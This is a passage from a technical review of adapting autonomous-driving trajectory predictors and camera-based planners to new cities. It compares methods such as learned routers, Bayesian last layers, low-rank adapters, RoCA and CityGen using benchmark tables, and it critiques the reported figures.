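| Constant velocity alone | 3.27 | 6.57 |
| Switch based on ensemble variance | 4.19 | 6.15 |
| Learned router | 3.05 | 4.41 |
| MTR trained on the target dataset | 0.41 | 0.75 |

Relative to MTR trained on the target dataset, the router recovers 59% of the transfer loss from Waymo to Argoverse and 15% in the other direction. Most of the larger gain needs no router, because always using constant velocity would recover 56%. The router's real advantage is that it beats both of its components in both directions. (Li and colleagues write that constant velocity beats MTR on the move from Argoverse to Waymo, but their own results show the reverse.)

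Ensemble variance is a much poorer guide. The switch based on it uses constant velocity whenever three MTR networks disagree by more than a set amount. In both directions, it does worse than the better of its two components alone.

MTR's errors are also suspiciously large. On Argoverse, the Waymo-trained model's best path ends 12.88 metres from the true endpoint on average. In Feng and colleagues' common format, a Waymo-trained MTR scored 3.63 on Argoverse 2, even with the confidence penalty. Li and colleagues say their two datasets share an input format, but a gap this large suggests that something besides the change of place, such as timing or length of history, caused part of the failure. If so, part of the router's gain may come from correcting that mismatch.

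When all the test data come from the familiar dataset, the router makes the predictions slightly worse, because it sometimes picks the worse of the two. Its benefit grows with the share of unfamiliar scenes and with the length of the prediction, from 4% at a tenth of a second to 57% at eight seconds. The router can only choose between the two predictions, so it can't help when both are wrong. If a car is about to enter an unfamiliar roundabout, for example, the neural network may predict the wrong exit, and the constant-velocity rule will predict a path straight across the middle.

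## Adapting a predictor with a small sample from the new city

A predictor that fails at an unfamiliar roundabout has to learn from local traffic, but a company that has just arrived in a city may have only a few hundred recorded samples. Companies usually use them for fine-tuning, which continues training from the weights learned in the source city, normally in smaller steps. A large predictor has tens of millions of weights, and a few hundred samples cannot determine them all. The network may learn patterns that appear in the sample only by chance, and it may lose abilities it learned in the source city. Most remedies restrict which weights can change, or by how much.

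### A last layer built for updating

Ivanovic, Harrison and Pavone (2022), in *Expanding the Deployment Envelope of Behavior Prediction via Adaptive Meta-Learning*, update only the last layer, and train the rest of the network so that this is enough. Their model extends Trajectron++, an existing predictor that builds a path step by step. It predicts a road user's next movement y as

y = Φw + ε,

where Φ holds features that the network computes from the scene, w is the last layer's list of weights and ε is random noise with variance Σ. The features keep their trained form in the new city. The weights have a normal distribution with mean w̄ and covariance S, and each observed movement updates it:

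- P = ΦSΦᵀ + Σ
- K = SΦᵀP⁻¹
- e = y − Φw̄
- new w̄ = w̄ + Ke
- new S = S − KΦS

Here P is the total variance of the prediction, e is its error, and K sets how far the weights move for a given error. Between observations, the method adds a little variance to S so that the weights can adapt to changing conditions.

An ordinary network's features are not designed for such updates, so Ivanovic and colleagues include the updates in training. The program steps through recorded traffic, updates w̄ and S after each movement, and scores the predictions that follow by their log-likelihood. It then passes the gradient back through the update equations, so the network learns features and noise variances that make the updates effective. Training a model to learn well from new data is called meta-learning.

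To see how an update works, suppose a model has one feature and one weight. The feature is 5, the distance in metres a car would cover in the next half second at the source city's usual speed. The weight has a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.04, and the noise variance is 1. The model predicts 5 metres, but the car moves only 4.

1. P = 5 × 0.04 × 5 + 1 = 2.
2. K = 0.04 × 5 / 2 = 0.1.
3. e = 4 − 5 = −1.
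4. The new mean is 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.9.
5. The new variance is 0.04 − 0.1 × 5 × 0.04 = 0.02.

For the same feature, the model now predicts 4.5 metres. A second car that moves 4 metres brings the prediction down to 4.33. The updates shrink because the weight's variance has halved, much as the estimate of left turns changed less with each additional car.

The noise variance depends on the scene. At a junction where the network predicts a variance of 9, the same error would move the weight only to 0.98, because an error there is weak evidence about the city.

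The updates use only the errors of predictions one step ahead. Predictions over several steps are no longer normally distributed, so the exact formulas would not apply.

### From Boston and Singapore to Palo Alto

Ivanovic and colleagues trained a predictor on nuScenes, from Boston and Singapore, and adapted it to the Lyft Level 5 dataset from Palo Alto. With 200 target samples, updating only the last layer gave a lower negative log-likelihood (NLL) than fine-tuning the whole network. Switching to fine-tuning after the first 100 updates lowered the NLL further. Last-layer updates also improved calibration steadily, while fine-tuning affected it unpredictably. The paper plots these results as curves and does not tabulate the errors.

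The same updates can run while the car drives, separately for each road user it tracks. Fine-tuning the whole network was slightly more accurate in that setting but too slow to run in real time.

Much of this adaptation may be to differences between the datasets rather than to Palo Alto. nuScenes and Lyft have different sampling rates, which also inflated the errors in Huang and colleagues' test. Ivanovic and colleagues attribute the overshoot in the model's first predictions to this mismatch, and show that the model corrects it after half a second of observation. The maps also differ, since only Lyft's marks lanes through junctions.

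They did tabulate errors for their pedestrian tests, which covered 20 moves between five recorded scenes. The average error was 0.96 metres for the best earlier method, 0.63 for their model with its updates switched off, and 0.59 with updates from each person's own recent movement. Most of the improvement therefore came from the underlying predictor. When the model was trained on the Univ scene, the updates raised the error in three of the four moves and left it unchanged in the fourth.

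### Learning while the car drives

A later paper, *T4P* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2024), rebuilt the Bayesian last layer on a newer transformer and compared it with the paper's own method. The comparison uses the same half-second interval for nuScenes and Lyft. The table gives the average error, in metres, of the best of six paths over six seconds.

| Predictor | nuScenes to Lyft | Waymo to Lyft | Waymo to nuScenes |
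|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, no adaptation | 1.12 | 0.62 | 1.15 |
| Bayesian last layer, updates off | 1.79 | 1.32 | 1.62 |
| Bayesian last layer, updates on | 1.46 | 0.98 | 1.50 |
| Kalman filter on an ordinary last layer | 1.01 | 0.62 | 1.12 |
| T4P | 0.78 | 0.55 | 1.00 |

The updates lower the Bayesian model's error by 8% to 26%. But the error starts so high that the adapted model still does worse than an unadapted standard predictor in five of the six moves that Park and colleagues tabulate, including three over a shorter period. They attribute this to the layer's reliance on random sampling. Because this is a competitor's version of the method on a different network, the original might not do as badly. Still, the result shows that improvement over a method's own unadapted version is a weak test.

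T4P gets the correct answers for training automatically, because six seconds after each prediction the car has observed what the other driver did. Updating every layer this way is risky, since a few delayed samples can damage what the network learned earlier. When a predictor trained on nuScenes was adapted to Lyft, the error was 0.86 metres when T4P updated only the decoder, the part that produces the paths, and 0.94 metres when it updated every layer.

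Park and colleagues added a second task, in which the network rebuilds hidden pieces of tracks and lanes. Updating the whole network on both tasks lowered the error to 0.78.

T4P also keeps a separate list of numbers for each road user and adjusts it while that road user is in view. Without these lists, adaptation reduces the network's error from 1.11 metres to 0.93. Nearly half of T4P's full improvement comes from adapting to individual road users, and most of that adaptation is lost when they leave view. At the end of each scene, T4P averages the lists and uses the averages as starting values for the next scene.

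### Retraining part of the Motion Transformer

*Transfer Learning Study of Motion Transformer-based Trajectory Predictions* (Ullrich, McMaster and Graichen, 2024) trained the Motion Transformer (MTR), one of the predictors Feng and colleagues tested, on Waymo data and then retrained different parts of it on simulated traffic on German roads. The table gives minADE in metres.

| Training on the German roads | Weights trained | Error on German roads | Error on Waymo |
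|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.53 | 0.89 |
| Whole network | 65.8 million | 0.65 | 1.93 |
| Encoder only | 5.1 million | 0.83 | 1.88 |
| Decoder only | 60.7 million | 0.96 | 1.60 |
| New layers on a frozen network | New layers only | 1.23 | 1.45 |
| Both datasets together | All | 1.95 | 0.89 |
| German roads alone, from scratch | All | 2.41 | 4.67 |

The encoder has 8% of the weights, but retraining it alone gives 79% of the improvement from retraining everything. Retraining only the decoder, which is twelve times as large, gives 64%. This may be because the new maps and simulated tracks mainly change the network's input, which the encoder processes.

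The target sample had 133,653 training scenarios, about four times as many as nuScenes, so the study shows which parts matter but not how they behave with a few hundred samples.

The last two rows also raise doubts about the training. The model trained only on the German roads, which should be the reference for transfer loss, did worse there than the Waymo model, which had never seen them. Joint training also did worse on the German roads than training without any German data. Ullrich and colleagues conclude that one model for several settings is not yet realistic, but Feng and colleagues' MTR trained on pooled data matched or beat the separately trained ones on every dataset. Training settings may explain the difference, since Ullrich and colleagues had to process one scenario at a time for lack of memory.

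Retraining the decoder and leaving the encoder unchanged can also work well. In *COTTA*, Park, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested QCNet, a predictor pretrained on Argoverse 2, on recordings from Daejeon and Sejong in South Korea. Its minADE was 0.767 metres without adaptation, 0.205 after fine-tuning the whole network and 0.182 after fine-tuning only the decoder. They do not report how much results varied between runs, so the difference between the last two may not be reliable. Some of the error before adaptation probably also came from the shorter input, because the Korean recordings give two seconds of history and the model was pretrained on five. The sample was also large, with about 494,000 training paths.

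### Low-rank adapters

Kothari, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Motion Style Transfer*, limit the kind of change as well as the number of weights. They assume that road users everywhere head for a goal and avoid collisions, and that places differ in only a few respects, such as preferred speed and distance from others. Their method freezes a layer's weight matrix W and adds a correction:

h′ = Wh + BAh,

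where h is the layer's input and h′ its output. Matrix A reduces the input to r numbers, and B spreads them back over the full output. If h has 200 entries, W has 40,000 weights. With r = 8, A and B together have 3,200. B starts at zero, so the network at first behaves exactly as it did in the source city.

The driving test uses the Lyft data. The network trained on most of the recorded route and then adapted to a stretch it had not seen, so the test covers a new part of the same city. The network acted as a planner, driving the car in closed loop for 25 seconds while other vehicles replayed their recorded movements. The table gives its error in metres.

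| Target samples | Whole network fine-tuned | Added layers, no rank limit | Low-rank adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 41.8 | 42.4 | 29.4 |
| 960 | 33.9 | 34.1 | 26.0 |
| 2,304 | 31.8 | 30.4 | 25.1 |

The adapters add about 5% more parameters, and they do better with 512 samples than whole-network fine-tuning does with 2,304. Freezing the original network and training unrestricted additions (middle column) is no better than fine-tuning, so the benefit comes from the low rank. The gain from more samples is modest, perhaps because they all come from a single pass along the new stretch, and a larger sample only covers that pass more densely.

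Kothari and colleagues also adapted a pedestrian predictor to an unfamiliar junction. With 20 recorded paths, the adapters reduced the final error from 33 to 21.7 pixels, while fine-tuning the whole network reduced it to 25.2. But the researchers used another 40 paths to choose the best version, so the method needed 60 local paths in total.

Which layers should get adapters depends on what has changed. For pedestrians at a new junction, adapting the layers that process the scene helped most, and adapting those that process past movement made the results worse. The reverse was true when the model was adapted from cars to trucks at the same junction. A new city may change both the scene and the way road users move.

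*Forecast-PEFT* (2024) similarly argues that fine-tuning every weight wastes part of what a network learned in pretraining, and it reports that training far fewer parameters did not reduce accuracy.

### Choosing a model or changing it

Keeping the trained models fixed and updating only how they are combined takes even less computation. *Online Aggregation of Trajectory Predictors* (2025) mixes predictors trained in different nuScenes cities and adjusts their weights during driving, based on how road users actually move. On the Lyft dataset, the mixture performs at least as well as any single predictor in it.

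In *To Route or to Adapt?*, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) measured how much a map-based planner could gain from choosing a set of adapters for each scene. The planner has four sets, each trained for one area, and they tested it in three other areas, all in Japan. They scored each path by its offset, the largest sideways distance from the line of the starting lane. The best single set had an average offset of 13.7 metres, and a perfect choice for every scene would have reduced it by only 0.9 metres. In a separate test, fine-tuning on 20 scenes from one of the new areas, mixed with old scenes, reduced the offset from 12.4 to 6.9 metres. The training reward came from the map and route, so these scenes needed no recorded driving.

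A low offset does not guarantee good driving, because a parked car has no offset and a car that correctly follows a bend has a large one. One rival method achieved low offsets by moving forward only 12 metres in eight seconds. In a related test, fine-tuning on three nuPlan cities lowered the planner's offset in the fourth, Singapore, from 8.6 to 5.6 metres, but its closed-loop score there fell from 0.86 to 0.60.

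*Lane-Aware Graph Attention Network for Multi-Vehicle Trajectory Prediction in Expressway Merge Zones* (2026) reports the largest recent gain from adapting a motion predictor with a small sample. A model trained on US freeways had an average error of 10.78 metres over three seconds on a Chinese expressway. Fine-tuning it on about 729 vehicles, with the encoder frozen, reduced the error by 77%, to 2.52 metres. The test section had a different layout from the one used for fine-tuning, so the model did not just memorise a stretch of road.

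The error before adaptation, however, is suspiciously large. After only one second, the predictions were 7.1 metres off, equivalent to an error of 25 km/h in each car's speed. Local driving habits can hardly explain that, because the speed can be calculated from the car's recent track. A difference in coordinates or recording format probably accounts for part of the error, and for part of the improvement after adaptation.

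### Forgetting the source city

Fitting the new sample more closely usually makes a predictor less accurate in the old city. In Ullrich and colleagues' study, fine-tuning the whole network more than doubled the error on the original Waymo data. Retraining only the encoder, which holds 8% of the weights, raised the error almost as much, so the number of weights changed is a poor guide to how much accuracy a network loses on the old data.

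Li, Javanmardi and colleagues compared several protections, using the same 20 target scenes for each. The table shows the average offset in the new areas and the total increase in offset across the four original areas.

| Protection | Offset in new areas (m) | Increase in original areas (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Pull all weights equally towards their old values | 4.0 | 37.8 |
| Pull the important weights harder | 8.2 | 4.7 |
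| Replay 200 scenes from the original areas | 6.9 | 0.9 |

The equal pull fits the new areas best but hardly protects the old ones. Schlauch and colleagues' informed model combines both kinds of pull. Replay gives the best compromise here.

Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *ContinualDrive*, found the same when they updated two planners on seven types of traffic scene in turn. The scene types were not different cities, and the samples were large. For one planner, the open-loop error on earlier types rose by 5.3 metres with full fine-tuning and by 8.8 metres with adapters holding 0.6% of the weights. Replaying 512 stored samples of each earlier type cut the rise with adapters to 0.3 metres. Even so, none of the main update methods measurably improved on the original planner in closed-loop tests.

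Replay also reduces forgetting in motion predictors, but less completely. *H2C* (2025) reports 23% less forgetting on average. In *Complementary Learning System Empowers Online Continual Learning of Vehicle Motion Forecasting* (2025), every method got worse at earlier tasks as it learned eight tasks in sequence, although a larger memory of old samples reduced the decline.

The adapters in ContinualDrive lost what they had learned earlier because every update changed the same adapters. A company could keep separate adapters for each city and load them by location. With Kothari and colleagues' method, removing BA restores the source model exactly, so adapting a Boston model to Singapore would not reduce its accuracy in Boston.

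Forgetting could still do harm in the new city. Ullrich and colleagues give the example of a car beginning a U-turn in the Waymo data, which the fine-tuned model no longer predicts well. A few hundred local samples may contain no U-turns, so fine-tuning could erase the ability to predict them even while the average error on local traffic falls. Replaying U-turns from the source city might preserve that ability if drivers in both cities make them similarly.

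## Camera-based planners moved between Boston and Singapore

The predictors covered so far receive tracks and usually a map, so other software has already worked out where the vehicles and lanes are. An end-to-end planner has to work this out from camera images, which look different in a new city. *CityGen* (Qian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists materials, lighting, vegetation, signs and architecture among the differences that a road map does not record.

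A camera-based planner has a backbone, which turns images into features, and a planning head, which turns the features into a path. A backbone trained only in Boston might learn to find the edge of the road by how Boston's pavements look. Its features could then be wrong in Singapore, even on a road of the same shape. Oncoming cars also appear on the opposite side of the image in Singapore.

Four recent studies moved camera-based planners between Boston and Singapore, the two cities in nuScenes. All four report two open-loop scores: the average distance between the planned path and the human driver's path over three seconds, and the collision rate, the percentage of plans that would hit something. The same cameras recorded both cities, so a change of camera cannot explain the worse scores after a move.

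### Pretraining a backbone without labels

Most backbones start from weights trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Self-supervised pretraining needs no labels, because the training targets come from the images. *Zero-Shot Cross-City Generalization in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naeinian, Hamza and colleagues, 2026), a New York University study, compared three such methods. MAE hides parts of an image and rebuilds the missing pixels. I-JEPA predicts the features of the hidden parts instead of their pixels. DINOv2 learns to produce matching features for different crops of the same image.

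They put each backbone into LAW, a planner that also learns to predict its own future features, and trained it on either 390 scenes from Boston or 310 from Singapore. Some backbones came pretrained on general photographs. The researchers pretrained others on nuScenes images, in a square format and in a wide one that keeps the camera's aspect ratio. During planner training, the backbone either stayed frozen or continued to learn. The table gives the error in metres for six of the 19 variants.

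| Backbone | Boston to Boston | Boston to Singapore | Singapore to Singapore | Singapore to Boston |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin, labelled photographs | 0.60 | 5.86 | 0.87 | 1.11 |
| I-JEPA, general photographs, frozen | 0.60 | 5.87 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| I-JEPA, driving images, square, frozen | 0.61 | 4.05 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| I-JEPA, driving images, wide, frozen | 0.79 | 0.95 | 2.50 | 3.50 |
| I-JEPA, driving images, wide, fine-tuned | 0.70 | 1.24 | 3.25 | 3.35 |
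| DINOv2, general photographs, fine-tuned | 2.38 | 3.50 | 3.69 | 3.80 |

The study's main result is the difference between the first and fourth rows. With the supervised Swin backbone, the error is 9.8 times as high in Singapore as in Boston, and the collision rate rises from 0.32% to 6.19%. With the wide, frozen I-JEPA backbone, the error is 1.2 times as high, and the collision rate falls from 0.65% to 0.49%.

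### Checking the ratios

The ratio improves partly because the I-JEPA planner does worse in Boston, where it was trained. Its error there is 32% higher than Swin's, and its collision rate is twice as high. But it also does well in Singapore in absolute terms. Its error of 0.95 metres is close to the 0.87 metres of a Swin planner trained there, though the best Singapore-trained planner in the study reaches 0.70.

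The move from Singapore to Boston contradicts the main result. When trained in Singapore, the same I-JEPA backbone has an error of 2.50 metres there and 3.50 metres in Boston, roughly three times Swin's error in both cities. The high error in Singapore also makes the usual measure of transfer loss meaningless for the move from Boston to Singapore. The Boston-trained planner is 1.55 metres more accurate in Singapore than the planner trained there, which mainly shows that the Singapore-trained planner learned badly.

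DINOv2's error rises by only 3% from Singapore to Boston, but the planner is nearly four metres off in both cities.

No backbone in the study does well in both directions. The square version of I-JEPA is excellent from Singapore to Boston and poor from Boston to Singapore, while the wide version does the opposite. Of the 12 variants pretrained on driving images, ten still have errors of 3.5 to 4.1 metres in Singapore. Naeinian and colleagues attribute the improvements to the pretraining because they kept the planner and its training the same. But they trained each variant only once, so the large differences between picture formats could come from training runs that happened to fail. Planners whose backbones started from random weights had errors of at most 3.81 metres in the reported tests, so replacing Swin with a different kind of network may account for part of the gain.

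Swin's errors in Singapore also suggest that it planned to drive at the wrong speed. They are 3.55 metres at the one-second mark, 5.88 at two seconds and 8.14 at three. Many nuScenes evaluations average the errors at all the half-second positions up to each mark. Under that convention, a plan that is too fast or too slow by v metres per second has errors of 0.75v, 1.25v and 1.75v. Swin's figures closely fit a v of about 4.7, or 17 km/h. A planner that only chose the wrong side of the road would be off by about the width of a lane, and its error would stop growing once it got there.

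This casts some doubt on Naeinian and colleagues' explanation that the planners do worse because of the change to left-hand traffic. A change of driving side doesn't always hurt map-based planners, either. *TerraZero* (2026) reports that a map-based policy trained only on US roads did as well in Singapore as one whose training included Singapore.

The paper's supplement gives different figures for the main result. It lists the wide, frozen I-JEPA planner's error in the city where it was trained as 1.38 metres for Boston instead of 0.79, and 4.52 metres for Singapore instead of 2.50. If 1.38 were correct, the Boston-trained planner would be more accurate in Singapore than in Boston. Several other same-city rows in the supplement are identical to the cross-city rows, which suggests copying mistakes, but these two figures don't match the cross-city rows.

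### Had the backbone already seen Singapore?

Naeinian and colleagues say they pretrained the backbone on nuScenes driving sequences and mention no restriction to one city. If they used the whole dataset, the backbone was trained on images of Singapore's streets before the planner was tested there. The test would then be closer to adaptation with unlabelled images from the target city than to strict zero-shot transfer, even though the planner had no examples of Singapore driving to imitate.

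Pretraining on images of the target city is not enough, since 10 of the 12 variants pretrained on nuScenes still failed in Singapore. It may have been necessary for the two that succeeded. Comparing a backbone pretrained on Boston images with one pretrained on the same number of images drawn from both cities would show whether it was.

### Four cities in NAVSIM

The same study includes a test on NAVSIM, a benchmark with recordings from Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. NAVSIM carries out the planned path in a simplified simulation and scores it as

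NC × DAC × (5 × EP + 5 × TTC + 2 × C) / 12,

where NC stands for avoiding collisions that are the car's fault, DAC for staying on the drivable area, EP for progress, TTC for keeping a safe time to collision and C for comfort. Naeinian and colleagues call the test closed-loop, but it is only partly so, because other road users follow the recording whatever the car does.

Each planner was trained in one city and tested in all four. The table shows percentage scores averaged over the three cities where the planner wasn't trained, for a planner with only cameras and for one that also has lidar. ResNet34 is the supervised backbone. The MAE backbone is the square, frozen version pretrained on driving images, and the I-JEPA backbone is the wide, frozen one from the main result.

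| Trained in | ResNet34, cameras | MAE, cameras | I-JEPA, cameras | ResNet34, with lidar | MAE, with lidar | I-JEPA, with lidar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 54.0 | 59.2 | 52.4 | 56.8 | 54.0 | 55.9 |
| Las Vegas | 52.1 | 55.0 | 50.8 | 55.8 | 56.9 | 56.5 |
| Pittsburgh | 56.8 | 61.3 | 56.5 | 55.7 | 56.6 | 55.6 |
| Singapore | 48.1 | 51.5 | 44.5 | 48.9 | 33.8 | 39.8 |

With cameras only, MAE improves the score for every training city, by 2.9 to 5.3 points and by 4.0 on average. This gain is better evidence for self-supervised pretraining than the nuScenes ratios because it is consistent. It also depends little on pretraining on images of the target cities, since an MAE backbone pretrained on general photographs gains 3.0 points on average over ResNet34, although that backbone is larger.

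The benefit does not extend to the planner with lidar. Naeinian and colleagues call the improvements there modest and uneven, but MAE lowers the score by 15 points when that planner trains in Singapore. The I-JEPA backbone used for the main nuScenes result does worse than ResNet34 in all four camera-only comparisons. *AD-E2E-JEPA* (2026) cites the study too broadly, as evidence that self-supervised pretraining improves end-to-end driving.

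The Singapore results also show how a small training set can hide a transfer loss. The supervised planner with lidar scores 41.0 in Singapore when trained there and 45.3 when trained in Las Vegas, but Las Vegas supplied 73 hours of training data and Singapore less than six. Training on all four cities raises its Singapore score to 59.9, so local data help when added to a large set from elsewhere.

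### RoCA: comparing a scene with stored examples

*RoCA* (2025), by Yasarla, Han and colleagues at the chip company Qualcomm, adds a Gaussian process to an existing planner. Schlauch and colleagues used one as the last layer of a predictor, but in *RoCA* it acts mainly as a teacher during training.

The planners they use summarise the car's own situation in a list of numbers called an ego token, and each nearby vehicle's in an agent token. RoCA stores 7,168 learned example tokens, each paired with a path from recorded driving, and sorts them into 112 groups of similar paths. For a new scene it picks a group and predicts

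path = w̄ + κ(e, B) κ(B, B)⁻¹ (W − w̄),

where e is the scene's token, B the example tokens in the group, W their paths, w̄ the average of those paths and κ a kernel that measures similarity.

Suppose a group has two examples that are very unlike each other, one ending 24 metres ahead and the other 16. Their average is 20. A new scene has a similarity of 0.8 to the first and 0.1 to the second, so the predicted endpoint is 20 + 0.8 × 4 − 0.1 × 4 = 22.8 metres. The variance is 1 − 0.8² − 0.1² = 0.35. If both similarities are 0.1, the predicted endpoint is 20 metres and the variance rises to 0.98. In an unfamiliar scene, RoCA therefore predicts a path close to the group's average, with high variance indicating that the prediction is uncertain.

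Training has three stages. The planner first learns in the source city as usual. The example tokens then learn to reproduce the planner's tokens and to predict the recorded paths. Finally, the planner trains again with an extra loss that pulls its output towards the Gaussian process's prediction. This loss is divided by the prediction's variance, which gives uncertain cases less weight, although Yasarla and colleagues write that it gives them more. The finished planner can run without the Gaussian process, so it needs no extra computation in the car.

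The RoCA paper tests its method with VAD and SparseDrive, two planners that also learn to detect vehicles and lanes. The table gives the error in metres in the target city.

| Training | VAD, Boston to Singapore | VAD, Singapore to Boston | SparseDrive, Boston to Singapore | SparseDrive, Singapore to Boston |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source city only | 1.245 | 1.157 | 0.904 | 1.014 |
| Source city only, with RoCA | 1.178 | 1.006 | 0.791 | 0.886 |
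| RoCA, plus target images without paths | 1.025 | 0.951 | 0.711 | 0.688 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on target data | 1.193 | 1.105 | 0.544 | 0.671 |
| RoCA, plus target data with paths | 0.946 | 0.890 | 0.492 | 0.511 |

Without any data from the target city, RoCA lowers the error by 5% to 13%. Some of this is a general improvement, since RoCA also lowers VAD's error by 16% and SparseDrive's by 3% in the ordinary nuScenes test, which mixes the two cities. For VAD, the gain is no larger after a change of city than without one.

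Yasarla and colleagues do not report errors in the source city or results for a planner trained only in the target city, but ordinary fine-tuning on the target data can serve as a rough reference. By that measure, RoCA without target data recovers about a third of the performance SparseDrive loses in each direction. With unlabelled target images, it recovers 54% in Singapore and 95% in Boston.

Training on the target city's own recordings does not work as a reference for VAD, because it lowers VAD's error by only about 4%. VAD does better with RoCA's guesses than with the paths that local drivers took, which suggests that the ordinary fine-tuning went badly. Every figure for the move from Singapore to Boston also appears in a table that is supposed to cover only turns, so one of the two tables must be wrong.

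A separate test with small samples is more relevant to a company with little local data. The table gives SparseDrive's error after the move from Boston to Singapore. "Selected" means the researchers chose the scenes where RoCA's Gaussian process was least certain.

| Share of Singapore data | Fine-tuning, random | Fine-tuning, selected | RoCA, random | RoCA, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.891 | 0.828 | 0.707 | 0.673 |
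| 10% | 0.839 | 0.815 | 0.656 | 0.604 |
| 15% | 0.823 | 0.793 | 0.633 | 0.561 |

Ordinary fine-tuning on a random 5% of the data, or roughly 600 frames, hardly improves on the unadapted planner's error of 0.904 metres. RoCA reaches 0.707 metres with the same frames, but it reaches 0.711 with images alone, so this many recorded paths add almost nothing. Both methods do better at every sample size when uncertain scenes are chosen instead of random ones. With 15% of the data chosen this way, RoCA comes close to the 0.544 metres that ordinary fine-tuning reaches with the full set.

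The conference version, *RoCA* (2026), adds a closed-loop result from the Bench2Drive simulator, where the method raises another planner's driving score from 77.7 to 80.4. That test does not involve a change of city.

### Correcting the planner while the car drives

In the city tests above, Yasarla and colleagues adapted the planner in advance, but they say that RoCA can also adapt it during a drive. Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, concentrate on adjusting a trained planner while it drives. Their method, P²-TTA, takes five steps at each new frame:

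1. Run the planner again on the previous frame and compare the position it predicts for the present moment with where the car is now.
2. Measure how unsure the planner's object detector is, using the entropy −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q). This is 0.69 for a detection with a probability q of 50% and 0.33 for one with 90%.
3. Add the squared distance from step 1 to the average entropy, and change the weights slightly to reduce the sum.
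4. Keep each changed weight within 0.005 of its recent average.
5. Undo the change unless it reduces the distance in step 1.

In SparseDrive the method changes only 7,680 of 86 million weights, which scale and shift the features in certain layers, and takes about 18 milliseconds per frame. (Fang and colleagues give the average share of changed weights as 0.11%, but their counts work out at about 0.01%.)

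Most of their tests add noise, fog or snow to the images. To study a change of city, they trained SparseDrive in Boston and tested it in three districts of Singapore.

| Tested in | Error before (m) | Collisions before | Error after (m) | Collisions after | Error gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-North | 1.06 | 0.45% | 0.90 | 0.25% | 35.6% |
| Queenstown | 1.08 | 0.10% | 0.98 | 0.06% | 21.3% |
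| Holland Village | 1.32 | 0.51% | 1.25 | 0.47% | 9.9% |
| Boston (for comparison) | 0.61 | 0.01% | | | |

The gap in this table is how much a planner's error rises from Boston to Singapore, since Fang and colleagues report no planner trained in Singapore to compare it with. Adaptation lowers the error in Singapore by 5% to 15%. On ordinary nuScenes images with no shift, it lowers the error by only 1.9% on average over five planners, so most of the improvement in Singapore seems to come from adapting to the new conditions.

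The feedback in step 1 has a more serious problem. A human drove the car in these recordings, so the car's position shows the planner what a competent local driver did. When an automated car follows its own plan, its position mostly shows what the planner decided. A planner that drives too fast would arrive where it had predicted and get no correction. The planner could still learn this way while a safety driver is driving the car.

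Fang and colleagues ran closed-loop tests in Bench2Drive, with noisy images instead of a new city, and the driving score improved for all five planners. But the tests covered only ten routes, and where several configurations were available, they reported the one with the highest score after adaptation.

The planner's weights also return to their original values after each 20-second scene. In the tests with noisy images, the first five frames of a scene showed no improvement, and the benefit generally grew after that. Keeping the updated weights for the next scene might help in a new city, where the shift lasts for the whole drive, but it would give errors more time to build up.

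### Singapore's streets with Boston's appearance

Qian and colleagues change the training images instead of the planner. Their diffusion model, CityGen, generates images by removing noise step by step. For each scene recorded in Singapore, it receives the outlines of the lanes, vehicles and pedestrians, projected into each camera's view. It also receives a description of Boston's appearance, which a vision-language model writes from unlabelled Boston video. The generated images show the Singapore scene in Boston's style. The lanes and vehicles stay in the same positions, so the original labels remain valid.

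Their benchmark, CityTransfer-Bench, uses all the nuScenes scenes from Singapore for training and all those from Boston for testing. Each model trains first on generated images and then on real ones from Singapore. The benchmark covers object detection, planning with UniAD, and road segmentation, which marks the parts of the road in a bird's-eye view.

| Training data | Detection score | Segmentation score | Planning error (m) | Collisions |
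|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore only | 10.2 | 43.5 | 1.045 | 0.442% |
| Singapore and simple image enhancement | 11.4 | 45.6 | 1.034 | 0.353% |
| Singapore and Panacea (another generator) | 10.8 | 39.8 | 0.982 | 0.555% |
| Singapore and CityGen | 13.1 | 50.8 | 0.984 | 0.350% |
| Singapore and Boston, real images | 16.5 | 76.0 | 0.871 | 0.373% |

CityGen closes 46% of the gap in detection, 23% in segmentation and 35% in planning error. The reference in the last row trained on more than twice as many real images, so part of each gap comes from the amount of data rather than the change of city. The collision rates are hard to interpret because CityGen's is lower than the reference's and simple image enhancement does almost as well.

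The generated images need Boston's style to help the planner. When Qian and colleagues generated images from descriptions of Singapore instead, the planning error was 1.169 metres, higher than with no generated images. But the approach can only correct appearance, so the images show Boston-like streets with Singapore's traffic driving on the left. This may be one reason the planner gains less than the detector, whose task does not involve choosing a side of the road.

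Qian and colleagues describe Boston as entirely unseen, although CityGen uses video from Boston. CityGen, like RoCA when it uses unlabelled images, needs someone to have driven a camera through the target city. That drive could also record paths for ordinary fine-tuning.

### Why the same two cities give such different losses

The table shows the planners before any adaptation. The last column gives the best available reference trained with data from the target city. "Older scoring" is the method used in VAD's own evaluation.

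| Planner and study | Move | Error at home | Error in new city | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAW with Swin, Naeinian and colleagues | Boston to Singapore | 0.60 | 5.86 | 0.87 |
| VAD, Yasarla and colleagues | Boston to Singapore | | 1.25 | 1.19 (fine-tuned) |
| VAD, same study, older scoring | Boston to Singapore | | 0.78 | |
| SparseDrive, Yasarla and colleagues | Boston to Singapore | | 0.90 | 0.54 (fine-tuned) |
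| SparseDrive, same study, older scoring | Boston to Singapore | | 0.70 | |
| SparseDrive, Fang and colleagues | Boston to Singapore | 0.61 | 1.06 to 1.32 | |
| LAW with Swin, Naeinian and colleagues | Singapore to Boston | 0.87 | 1.11 | 0.60 |
| UniAD, Qian and colleagues | Singapore to Boston | | 1.05 | 0.87 (both cities) |

The scoring method alone can change the reported error substantially. Yasarla and colleagues report VAD's error in Singapore as 1.25 metres under a standardised evaluation and 0.78 metres under the older one, and note that earlier evaluations treated invalid frames differently. Studies also differ in which positions they average. A plan that is one metre per second too slow has an average error of 2.0 metres if only the positions at one, two and three seconds are counted. The same plan's error is 1.25 metres if the errors at every half-second up to each of those times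 are averaged, and the three results are then averaged.
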